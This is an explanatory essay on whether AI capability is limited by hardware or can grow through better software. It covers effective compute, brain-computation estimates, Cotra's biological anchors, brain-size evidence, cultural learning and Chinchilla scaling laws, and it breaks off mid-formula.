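# Does intelligence scale with computing power, and can self-improving software overcome hardware limits?

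## What is the argument that hardware limits keep AI below human level?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software, so it needs hardware to run. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks, programs that contain billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set these numbers by training the network, which means running it on huge amounts of text, code and other data and adjusting the numbers slightly after each error. Specialised chips in very large data centres do the arithmetic needed to train the network and to use it afterwards.

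Some researchers and commentators argue that AI will run short of hardware before it matches people, or will surpass them only slowly and visibly, because chips cost money, use electricity and are subject to physical limits. If this hardware-limit argument is right, governments have time to notice dangers and can control AI by tracking chips. But they can't rely on having that time, or on tracking chips, if better software can make up for missing hardware.

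### How researchers count computation

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and they measure its rate in operations per second (FLOP/s). Training compute is the number of operations used to produce a finished model. Inference compute is used to run that model afterwards. Experiment compute is used to test ideas in trial runs outside the final training run. A company has to divide its chips among these uses, and a shortage can limit one use but not another. For example, a company might own enough chips to train a very capable model but too few to run a million copies of it.

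The number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to its ability, because the software keeps changing. Suppose a company needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that reaches a certain test score, and a year later, with better methods, it needs only a third as much. Algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability, has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If the company also uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its new model, its effective compute is 4 × 3 = 12 times the original figure, and it can expect roughly the capability that 12 times the compute would have produced with the old methods.

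Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) do the same calculation for all the world's AI hardware in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past human level. Each year, compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on chips about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute. They warn that each factor is uncertain. On these figures, better software multiplies effective compute by 3 each year, nearly as much as the 3.75 from new hardware.

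### The premises

Set out in full, the hardware-limit argument runs as follows.

1. Requirement: human-level ability needs at least some number of operations, H.
2. Supply: the hardware available provides less than H, or will stop growing before it provides that much.
3. Software: better algorithms, data and training methods cannot lower H by much.
4. Therefore AI stays below human level.

H can be either the total number of operations needed to train such a system or the number of operations per second needed to run one. In both cases, the conclusion follows from the premises.

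A little algebra shows how the premises depend on each other. Let H₀ be the training compute that human-level ability would take with present software, C the training compute available, and A the factor by which algorithmic efficiency has improved since. Better software brings the requirement down to H₀/A, so AI reaches human level once C ≥ H₀/A, which is the same as

C × A ≥ H₀.

The left-hand side is effective compute. It stays below H₀ for good only if both C and A stop growing before it gets there. If C froze tomorrow at a hundredth of H₀, software would have to improve a hundredfold to close the gap, which would take a little over four years at a factor of 3 per year. Software might not keep up that pace with frozen hardware, since researchers find better methods partly by running experiments on the same chips.

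### Four versions

People who make the argument seldom defend every premise, and they put their evidence behind different ones.

The oldest version treats the brain's computing power as a threshold. Its defenders estimate how many operations per second a human brain performs, call that number H, and ask when computers will reach it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used this method to predict brain-level hardware around 2020 and human-level AI around 2030. Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, used it in *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I* to argue that a technological singularity (runaway progress driven by superhuman AI) was unlikely this century, because Kurzweil's neuroscience was out of date and a single neuron does work comparable to a small neural network. A critical reply, *Comments on "The Singularity Is Nowhere Near"*, gives the resulting estimate as 10²¹ FLOP/s and disputes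 how Dettmers arrived at it. This version rests on the requirement premise. It also relies on the software premise, since it assumes that a machine must do as many operations as a brain to perform as well.

Other writers put no figure on H and rely on the supply premise, arguing that hardware growth is about to end. Dettmers has also moved in this direction. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he traces most talk of superintelligence to "one fundamental misunderstanding of AI and scaling: computation is physical." The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) summarizes his argument that moving data between memory and processor takes time and holds back progress, however fast the processor is. Dan Fu argued the other side on the same programme, replying that developers still leave much of their existing chips' performance unused.

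The evidence on supply is mixed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that gains in graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, have generally come with higher energy use and higher prices. A leading NVIDIA chip of 2025 drew 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as top conventional processors and cost almost five times as much. But computing power is still growing. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. According to the same dashboard, training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, which is the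 best support for the supply premise. No company can keep that up indefinitely, so companies may run out of money for more computing power well before they reach physical limits.

Other writers argue for a permanent ceiling. A physical ceiling, such as one set by the minimum energy that computation takes, supports the supply premise by capping what any future hardware could deliver. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the boldest mathematical claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They imagine an engineer who has perfect data on how people behave and can use any machine-learning method, present or future, to find an algorithm that behaves approximately as people do. They offer a proof that this task is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case without the amount of computation growing explosively as the problem gets larger. They conclude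 that systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. This in effect defends both the requirement and software premises, because it implies that H is out of reach and that better software cannot lower it. Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods frequently do well in practice.

According to the last version of the argument, AI may come to do AI research as well as people, but this would not lead far without more chips. Genewein and colleagues write that even purely digital researchers running at superhuman speed must run "larger and larger experiments and wait for their outcomes". They list this as one possible source of friction and do not predict that progress would stall. This version depends only on the software premise, here the claim that software cannot improve much while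 hardware stands still. It no longer supports the original conclusion that hardware limits keep AI below human level, because it concerns only how far AI goes after reaching that level.

### Why the software premise carries the weight

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the classic challenge to any such limit in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that "an ultra-intelligent machine could design even better machines", that an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

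Good did not separate hardware from software. At one point he pictures a machine improving itself "by acquiring new equipment", and a defender of the supply premise can fairly object that equipment takes time to build, whoever designs it. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to construct. The objection does not apply to software. Devising a better training method is also an intellectual activity, and developers can run the new method on the chips they already own.

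The requirement and supply premises concern things that people can at least estimate, such as how neurons work, how many chips factories produce and what electricity costs. The software premise is a claim about every algorithm not yet found, including those that a machine better than any human researcher might find. A defender can answer that Good's explosion never begins if hardware is too scarce for the first such machine. But software can improve before that machine exists. Human researchers have been lowering H for years, and Genewein and colleagues note that present systems already speed up AI research somewhat, for example by making programming faster.

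*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a real case for the premise. It argues that efficiency gains must end somewhere, because training a billion parameters will always take more than one subtraction. In older fields, the large savings came early. Programmers went from the slow sorting method BubbleSort in 1956 to the fast QuickSort in 1959, and later methods have been only slightly better. Even an efficient learner needs something to learn from, so once AI has absorbed what people have written down, new knowledge has to come from slow experiments in the real world.

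A reader objected that current AI learns far less efficiently than people do. The essay's writer, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, agreed that the step about algorithms was "the weakest one", but defended it on the grounds that neural networks of a now common type date from the 1980s and researchers with slow computers had every reason to find large savings long ago. The writer also admitted that "somewhere there must be huge efficiency gains", since the brain runs on about 12 watts while AI companies fill server farms. Some of those gains may lie in the brain's biological hardware or in what evolution built into it, the writer added, in which case software alone could not capture them.

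Good himself doubted the requirement premise. Neurons are unreliable, and he suspected that the brain uses many of its operations for redundancy, so that its total "might be far greater than is necessary" for a computer with reliable parts. But he went too far in saying that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument establishes that a sufficiently able machine could look for better software, but not how much there is to find or whether each discovery makes the next one easier or harder, and the speed of any explosion depends on both.

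### What "below human level" can still mean

Read literally, the conclusion of the hardware-limit argument is already false for many tasks. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from 2026 that include two on mathematical problems human experts had failed to solve. OpenAI's systems produced a proof of finite-time blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, meaning that the equations for a fluid under an outside force can break down after a finite time. Another AI run produced a proposed proof, written for the proof-checking program Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Both results came from existing chips, so the available hardware is at least H for this kind of research mathematics, and it makes little sense to treat H as one number for all human abilities.

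One open question is whether AI can match the breadth of human ability. Genewein and colleagues call current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level in all areas. They name continual learning after training, work with very long contexts and robust planning as weak points. These weaknesses could be due to limited hardware or to the lack of a better method. The argument of van Rooij and colleagues concerns this breadth, since they ask for human-like behaviour in any situation, which a machine can lack even if it can prove theorems.

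AI research is the ability that matters most to the argument, because a system that does it well works directly on lowering H for everything else. How far such a system could get with a fixed stock of chips affects how far and how fast AI surpasses people. Genewein and colleagues think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems working together, and they expect diminishing returns or hard limits on effective compute to determine where progress ends.

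Dettmers still doubts that human-level general AI will arrive, but he does not dispute that present systems are useful. Dettmers (2026) holds that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, should write more than 90% of code and text. The limit he stresses there is the number of GPUs. Even an agent that could do every task could not do them all at once, and he expects people to keep choosing which tasks the chips are used for.

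## What do brains show about the hardware that intelligence needs?

The human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence, so it is the natural basis for estimating H, the computation that such intelligence needs. If a brain performs a certain number of operations per second, that number must be enough with the right software. Brains also offer evidence on how much of human ability comes from brain size and how much from design or learning.

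### How many operations does a brain perform?

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so any figure has to come from a comparison. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do part of its job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, assumed that the retina detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so replacing a retina takes

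10⁶ points × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up by size gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10¹³.

Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 2020s, and he was about right. His first step is the weakest, because the retina does much more than find edges. It also anticipates motion and adapts to changing light. Neural networks trained to predict what the retina's output cells do seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate for it.

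That criticism comes from Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts on the question for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried four methods and relied most on counting the signals that pass between neurons. A shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), sets out the steps:

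1. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second.
3. Modelling the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The same range allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for modeling whether each of the 10¹¹ neurons fires. Carlsmith guessed that learning and the brain's slower chemical signals would not add much, though he was unsure about learning. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. The estimate of 10²¹ that critics attribute to Dettmers is therefore at the high end of Carlsmith's estimates.

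Carlsmith compares estimating the computing power needed to match the brain to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder can learn from the count how many bricks are enough for a bridge like that, but a better design might use far fewer. Like Good, he suspects that much of the brain's activity is redundant, and he adds that evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. He found the reasons for a lower estimate more persuasive than those for a higher one.

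### Would one gaming computer be enough?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the requirement is much lower. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he asks what it would take to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning a system that can do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes researchers have known how to build such a system for about three years and have had time to make it efficient.

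Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count but uses the lower number of synapses and allows one operation per signal, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He argues that even this is far too high. A laptop that simulates every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers does thousands of times more work than one that multiplies them directly, and copying the brain neuron by neuron may be wasteful in the same way. Byrnes thinks avoiding this waste could take 100 times less computation, though he admits he has no justification for that number. He therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. An Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one such card is enough for human-level AGI at human speed.

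A processor also has to store information and fetch it in time, and estimates of the storage needed vary widely. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, or 100 terabytes. Byrnes guessed 10 gigabytes, one ten-thousandth as much. He reasoned that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, stores roughly what a language model does, and that this would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. In 2024 he raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. He kept his headline probabilities, although he had assumed the card could hold only 16 gigabytes.

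Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about brains and AI, gives figures that point to a larger machine. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he estimates that the brain has about 10 terabytes of capacity and performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. A high-end GPU holds about 100 gigabytes and can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, but it can fetch only about 10¹² numbers from memory per second. Matching the brain synapse for synapse would then take about 100 GPUs, measured by either storage or memory traffic. Byrnes answers that a synapse is part of a circuit as well as a place to store information. The brain may need a thousand synapses to use one fact in a thousand calculations, while a chip can store that fact once and reuse it.

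Nobody can settle this dispute without knowing the algorithm, but it matters more for who could run such a system than for whether anyone could. Most households couldn't get a hundred GPUs, but a company that owns hundreds of thousands could easily supply them. Memory traffic is also a smaller problem for a company running many copies at once than for someone running a single copy, because the company can fetch each stored number once and use it for all the copies.

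Cannell's other objection is about energy. A brain that does 10¹⁴ operations per second on 10 watts spends 10⁻¹³ joules on each. Cannell calculates that a millionfold improvement would require less energy per operation than conventional computing can reliably work with, so he doesn't expect hardware to become vastly more energy-efficient than the brain. Even if he is right, AI doesn't have to match the brain's efficiency to be affordable. Byrnes points out that a machine drawing 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would use about $2 of electricity an hour, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

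### The computation in an upbringing

All these figures are for running a mind, not for training one. A person becomes a capable adult in about 30 years, which is roughly 10⁹ seconds. At Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain's total over that time is

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

AI developers passed that figure some time ago. OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, a tenth of the figure for a human upbringing. Cannell puts GPT-4, from 2023, at about 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI has estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, 500 times the figure for an upbringing. If training runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the largest of late 2026 use more than 10²⁷ FLOP.

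If the estimate of 10²⁴ operations is roughly right, a shortage of training compute can't explain why AI systems still lack some human abilities. The brain must then learn more from each operation, through a better learning method, better data or a better starting point. It certainly learns more from each word. A child has heard about 100 million words by the early teens, while Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 100,000 times as much text.

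The comparison has weaknesses on both sides. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s implies 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP for an upbringing, and Grok 4's training used only five times the top figure. At 10²¹ FLOP/s the total would be 10³⁰ FLOP, far above any training run so far. A count of words also leaves out the huge amount that children see, hear and touch. On the other hand, a language model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages in one training run, which no person does in 30 years.

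A defender of the hardware-limit argument can also reply that a child doesn't start from nothing. The brain's design took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, and AI developers may have to do that search themselves. This is a fair point, but Moravec notes that the human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the connections of 100 billion neurons. Evolution could supply a layout and a way of learning, but each child has to learn most of the rest. A good layout may still be very hard to find.

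Cannell estimates that training a human-level system on GPUs takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. He doubts that anyone will suddenly find a method many orders of magnitude better, because evolution arrived at similar neural designs in several separate lineages and AI researchers have now rediscovered them. Even if no software can beat the brain, matching it would still greatly reduce training compute, since Grok 4 used 5 to 500 times as much as Cannell's estimate.

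Other writers think software can be much more efficient than the brain. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can complete only about 100 steps in sequence when it recognises something quickly. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence. Some tasks that a brain can only do with huge numbers of neurons working in parallel may therefore take much less computation on a chip. Cannell replies that a chip working strictly in sequence leaves most of its transistors idle, and that the AI systems making progress run on highly parallel hardware. Both points are sound, but neither establishes how much computation software could save for intelligence as a whole.

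### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy used evidence about brains to forecast when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning a system that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. She then projected how fast computation would become cheaper, how much more developers would spend, and how far better algorithms would reduce the compute needed.

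For the first step she used six quantities from biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI gives the median requirement for each and the weight that Cotra placed on it:

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets useful feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
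| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% of her probability for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low. She considered her largest source of uncertainty to be the "horizon", the amount of experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback at once, while one that learns to run a company might wait years.

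Her lifetime anchor is 10,000 times the 10²⁴ FLOP worked out above, partly because she expected human engineers to do worse than nature, as they have with many other technologies. She gave the anchor little weight because it implied that developers might already have had enough compute. She put most of the weight on figures between 10³² and 10³⁷ FLOP, and her median date for transformative AI was about 2050.

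That date now looks much too late, mostly because software improved faster than Cotra expected. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that she came close on spending and on the price of computation. But she expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by about 30% a year, and it grew by about 200%. Her main evidence was a paper on image classifiers, which measured how little computation newer programs needed to match one from 2012. Researchers later found much faster gains on harder tasks, where there was more room for improvement. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic efficiency than on the other three main parts of her model.

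A small error in a yearly rate becomes a large error in a date. Suppose the requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, the median of Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor, and developers start from GPT-3's 10²³. Effective compute has to grow 300-billion-fold. The forecast implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, which takes almost 21 years. The actual rate has been 10.7 times a year, which takes 11. Correcting the software figure alone brings the time down to between 12 and 13 years, so software accounts for most of the difference. (Cotra's own model was more complicated, since it let growth in spending and hardware level off.)

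In 2023, Tom Davidson published an extension of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median date to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put Epoch AI's measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

Yudkowsky rejects the whole method. He argues that the computation needed to build a mind depends on how much the builders know, and that we can't learn that relationship from biology. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Computers use energy so differently from brains that the comparison is worthless, and Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of computation. He also doubts that one number can represent progress in algorithms. If it could, a developer with the methods of 2006 should have been able to match the best Go program of 2016 by using 8 to 16 times its computing power, which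 he finds absurd. In his view, researchers switch to new methods as well as making old ones more efficient.

Cotra's defenders reasonably reply that an anchor can still be useful as an upper bound. Epoch AI describes training one giant model as an unusually brute-force route to AI, so a forecast based on it gives a soft upper bound on the date. Alexander adds that the revolution Yudkowsky expected has not happened. Developers kept scaling up neural networks, and with the right growth rates, Cotra's model gives a date close to what many forecasters now expect. The main exception is that since 2024 developers have also gained a lot by letting models reason for longer before they answer. Alexander considers this change too small to count as a new paradigm, but it fits Yudkowsky's point that new methods use computation in ways that earlier forecasts leave out.

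Yudkowsky and Cotra both expect H to fall as knowledge grows, but they disagree about whether anyone can predict how fast. Their dispute therefore matters less to the hardware-limit argument than it seems to.

### Does a bigger brain make a cleverer animal?

Whales and elephants have much larger brains than people but are not as clever, which suggests that intelligence is not mainly a matter of hardware. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel made better comparisons possible by dissolving brain tissue into an even suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she reports about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, about 16 billion of them in the cortex. That total is close to what one would expect in a primate brain of that size. Among rodents, species with more neurons also have larger ones, so a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons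 would weigh more than 30 kilograms.

An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement. Its cortex has only 5.6 billion, fewer than a human cortex has. The number of neurons in the cortex therefore tracks intelligence better than brain size does, which suggests that hardware matters when one counts the right part of it. One exception is the long-finned pilot whale, which has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human number. One possible explanation is that whales have no hands and live where there is little to build, but this relies on the whale's body and environment rather than its brain hardware.

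The amount of hardware needed also depends on the task. Byrnes discusses a remark by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that a program can play superhuman chess with far less hardware than an insect's brain. A network that plays at that level probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Science may be harder than chess by any amount, so this comparison can't be used to estimate H. But it shows that people can badly misjudge how much hardware a task needs when they go by how hard it feels.

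Chimpanzees are the closest comparison with people. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has two to three times as many neurons in the cortex. The two lineages separated only about six or seven million years ago, which is a short time for a new kind of brain to evolve. Yet only people have built cities and gone to the Moon. Some writers conclude that intelligence rises sharply once hardware passes a threshold. Others think a few small changes in design caused the gap, in which case a modest improvement in software might also make AI much more intelligent.

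Byrnes has since based a forecast on this kind of reasoning. People invented farming, science and computers with the same brain design, so he believes that the cortex runs a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm. Whoever finds it might quickly build AI that passes human level, using very little hardware. But neuroscientists have looked for such an algorithm for decades without finding it. Even if it exists, half-finished versions might be useful enough to attract large companies, and progress would then be more gradual than Byrnes expects.

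Christiano gives the best reply to the chimpanzee comparison. Evolution selected chimpanzees for survival in forests, never for inventing technology, so their poor record at it is weak evidence of what a brain of that size could do. AI developers work directly on the abilities they want at every stage, so they are less likely to see one small change turn a nearly useless system into a brilliant one.

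Brain size makes a smaller difference among people. Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015), in *Meta-Analysis of Associations Between Human Brain Volume and Intelligence Differences*, combined 88 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Volume therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation). On a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average would score, on average, 3.6 points above the mean. The true correlation may be lower, since the team found signs that researchers had often left weak results unpublished.

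The weak correlation between brain volume and intelligence shows that people with nearly the same amount of hardware can differ widely in ability. Large increases in hardware could still matter, because a weak effect over a narrow range can become a large one over a wide range. Healthy adult brains differ in volume by much less than a factor of two, while developers have increased training compute by many factors of ten.

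### The part that people learn from each other

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a different explanation for why people outdo chimpanzees. He argues that people learn from each other, so each generation can add to what the last one knew, and that individuals are not especially good at solving new problems. Henrich points to European explorers who starved in places where local people lived comfortably. Sir John Franklin's men died in the Canadian Arctic in the 1840s, in a region where Inuit had hunted for centuries. The men had brains as good as anyone's, but they didn't know how to hunt seals through the ice or make the right clothes.

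Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), whose experiment Henrich draws on, gave the same set of tests to 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and cause and effect, but roughly twice as well on social tasks, which included learning a solution by watching someone else. Two-year-olds may be a poor guide to adults, whose reasoning develops far beyond a chimpanzee's. That later development could reflect either brainpower or culture, because those years are also full of teaching.

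The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland come closer to a natural experiment. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people in this isolated group, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows and arrows. They went without these tools for about 40 years, until Inuit arrived from Baffin Island and taught them the skills again. Their abilities fell and then recovered without any change in their brains.

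People have had brains of about the present size for at least 200,000 years but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. Nearly everything that separates a modern engineer from a Stone Age hunter is therefore knowledge, which is closer to software than to hardware. AI systems should be able to build up knowledge even faster because, as Moravec noted in 1998, what one robot learns can be copied to others, while every animal has to learn for itself.

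The total hardware behind human culture grew even though each brain stayed the same size, because the number of brains rose from a few million at the start of farming to more than eight billion. That left about 2,000 times as many people to make discoveries and pass them on. The equivalent for AI would be running more copies, which takes more chips or more efficient ways of running each copy. Language models already have much of the benefit of culture, because they learn from what people have written down.

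## How much does capability rise when only computation is added?

AI developers can measure how much extra hardware helps by itself. They keep the training method fixed, train many models with different amounts of compute, and fit a formula, called a scaling law, that predicts a model's error from its size and data, and so from its training compute. Nobody can do the equivalent with people, by enlarging a brain and keeping everything else about the person the same.

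### The Chinchilla formula

The most widely used scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. In 2022 they trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and used the results to design a larger model, Chinchilla. Their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the model's error. For each token, researchers take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and then take the negative natural logarithm of that probability. L is the average over many tokens, so a perfect predictor would have an error of 0.
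- E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It is above zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. A and α determine how much error comes from the model being too small.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data. B and β determine how much error comes from having too little data.

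Hoffmann's team published poor values for the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the original data points off a graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the team's fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, and that rounding had made the published values worse. The corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

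Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The corrected fit implies that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a given amount of compute. At that ratio, a hundred times as much compute allows ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the original advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens is sound.

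Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, which needs about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Its predicted error is

1.8172 + 0.1815 + 0.1746 = 2.1733.

With a hundred times the compute, the developer can train a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is the size of Chinchilla itself. The predicted error is then

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739.

A hundredfold increase in compute lowers the error by only 0.20, or 9%. Compute can reduce only the part of the error above the floor E, and that part falls from 0.356 to 0.157.

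*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the rule for this part when a developer divides each budget well. It shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α+β), which is −0.178 with the corrected constants. Each doubling of compute removes about 12% of the remaining avoidable error, and halving that error takes about 49 times the compute. Equal steps therefore become more and more expensive:

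- Going from 0.4 above the floor to 0.3 takes 5 times the compute.
- Going from 0.3 to 0.2 takes another 10 times.
- Going from 0.2 to 0.1 takes another 49 times.
- No amount of compute removes the last 0.1.

Even these figures assume that the developer can find more data. If Chinchilla's developers had kept their 1.4 trillion tokens and used all their extra compute to add parameters, the error would have stayed above 1.89. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 58 trillion tokens at the recommended ratio, almost four times what Meta used for Llama 3. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. They think more capable models might produce good training data themselves, for example through simulations, although today's models can get worse when trained on text that other models wrote.

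### How far can anyone extrapolate?

Scaling laws extrapolate well over moderate ranges of compute. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to models of particle collisions and used it to predict the error of five larger models. All five predictions were within 1%, although the largest model used 113 times as much compute as any in the fit.

Predictions depend on the choice of formula, though. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted two formulas to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to predict the error of a model with 12 billion. The formula without a constant floor predicted an error 0.50 too low, which is more than twice the gain from the hundredfold increase above.

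Even the right formula can leave forecasts very uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of results and searched for every version of the Chinchilla formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The highest and lowest estimates of the compute needed to reach the same error differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of that spread came from poor fitting, but two nearly perfect fits to artificial data still differed 75-fold.

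Training Grok 4 took about 850 times as much compute as training Chinchilla, and most models in Hoffmann's data were much smaller than Chinchilla. The formula is a good guide to how returns change as compute increases, but it can't predict how much compute human-level ability would take.

### Why a small fall in error can matter

A 9% fall in error greatly raises the probability a model gives to a whole passage, because the error is a logarithm averaged over single tokens. A model with an error of 2.17 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%, and one with an error of 1.97 gives it about 14%. These probabilities multiply from token to token, so over a passage of 100 tokens the larger model gives the real text about 450 million times as much probability as the smaller one.

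The improvement is also uneven across tokens. Even small models predict most tokens well, such as those that end a common phrase. Much of the avoidable error is on harder tokens, such as those that give the result of a calculation or the next step of a proof, which take knowledge or reasoning to predict.

Long tasks magnify small gains further. If a model must get 50 steps right in a row, it completes the task about 8% of the time at 95% accuracy per step, and about 61% of the time at 99%. Someone who looks only at finished tasks will see a sudden leap, although the model's accuracy per step improved gradually. Genewein and colleagues mention analyses suggesting that some apparent leaps in ability come from the choice of measure. But the completion rate still matters to anyone who needs the whole task done.

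### From training compute to test scores

Error on text doesn't show which tasks a model can do, so researchers also compare training compute with test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links this number to a model's expected score on one benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

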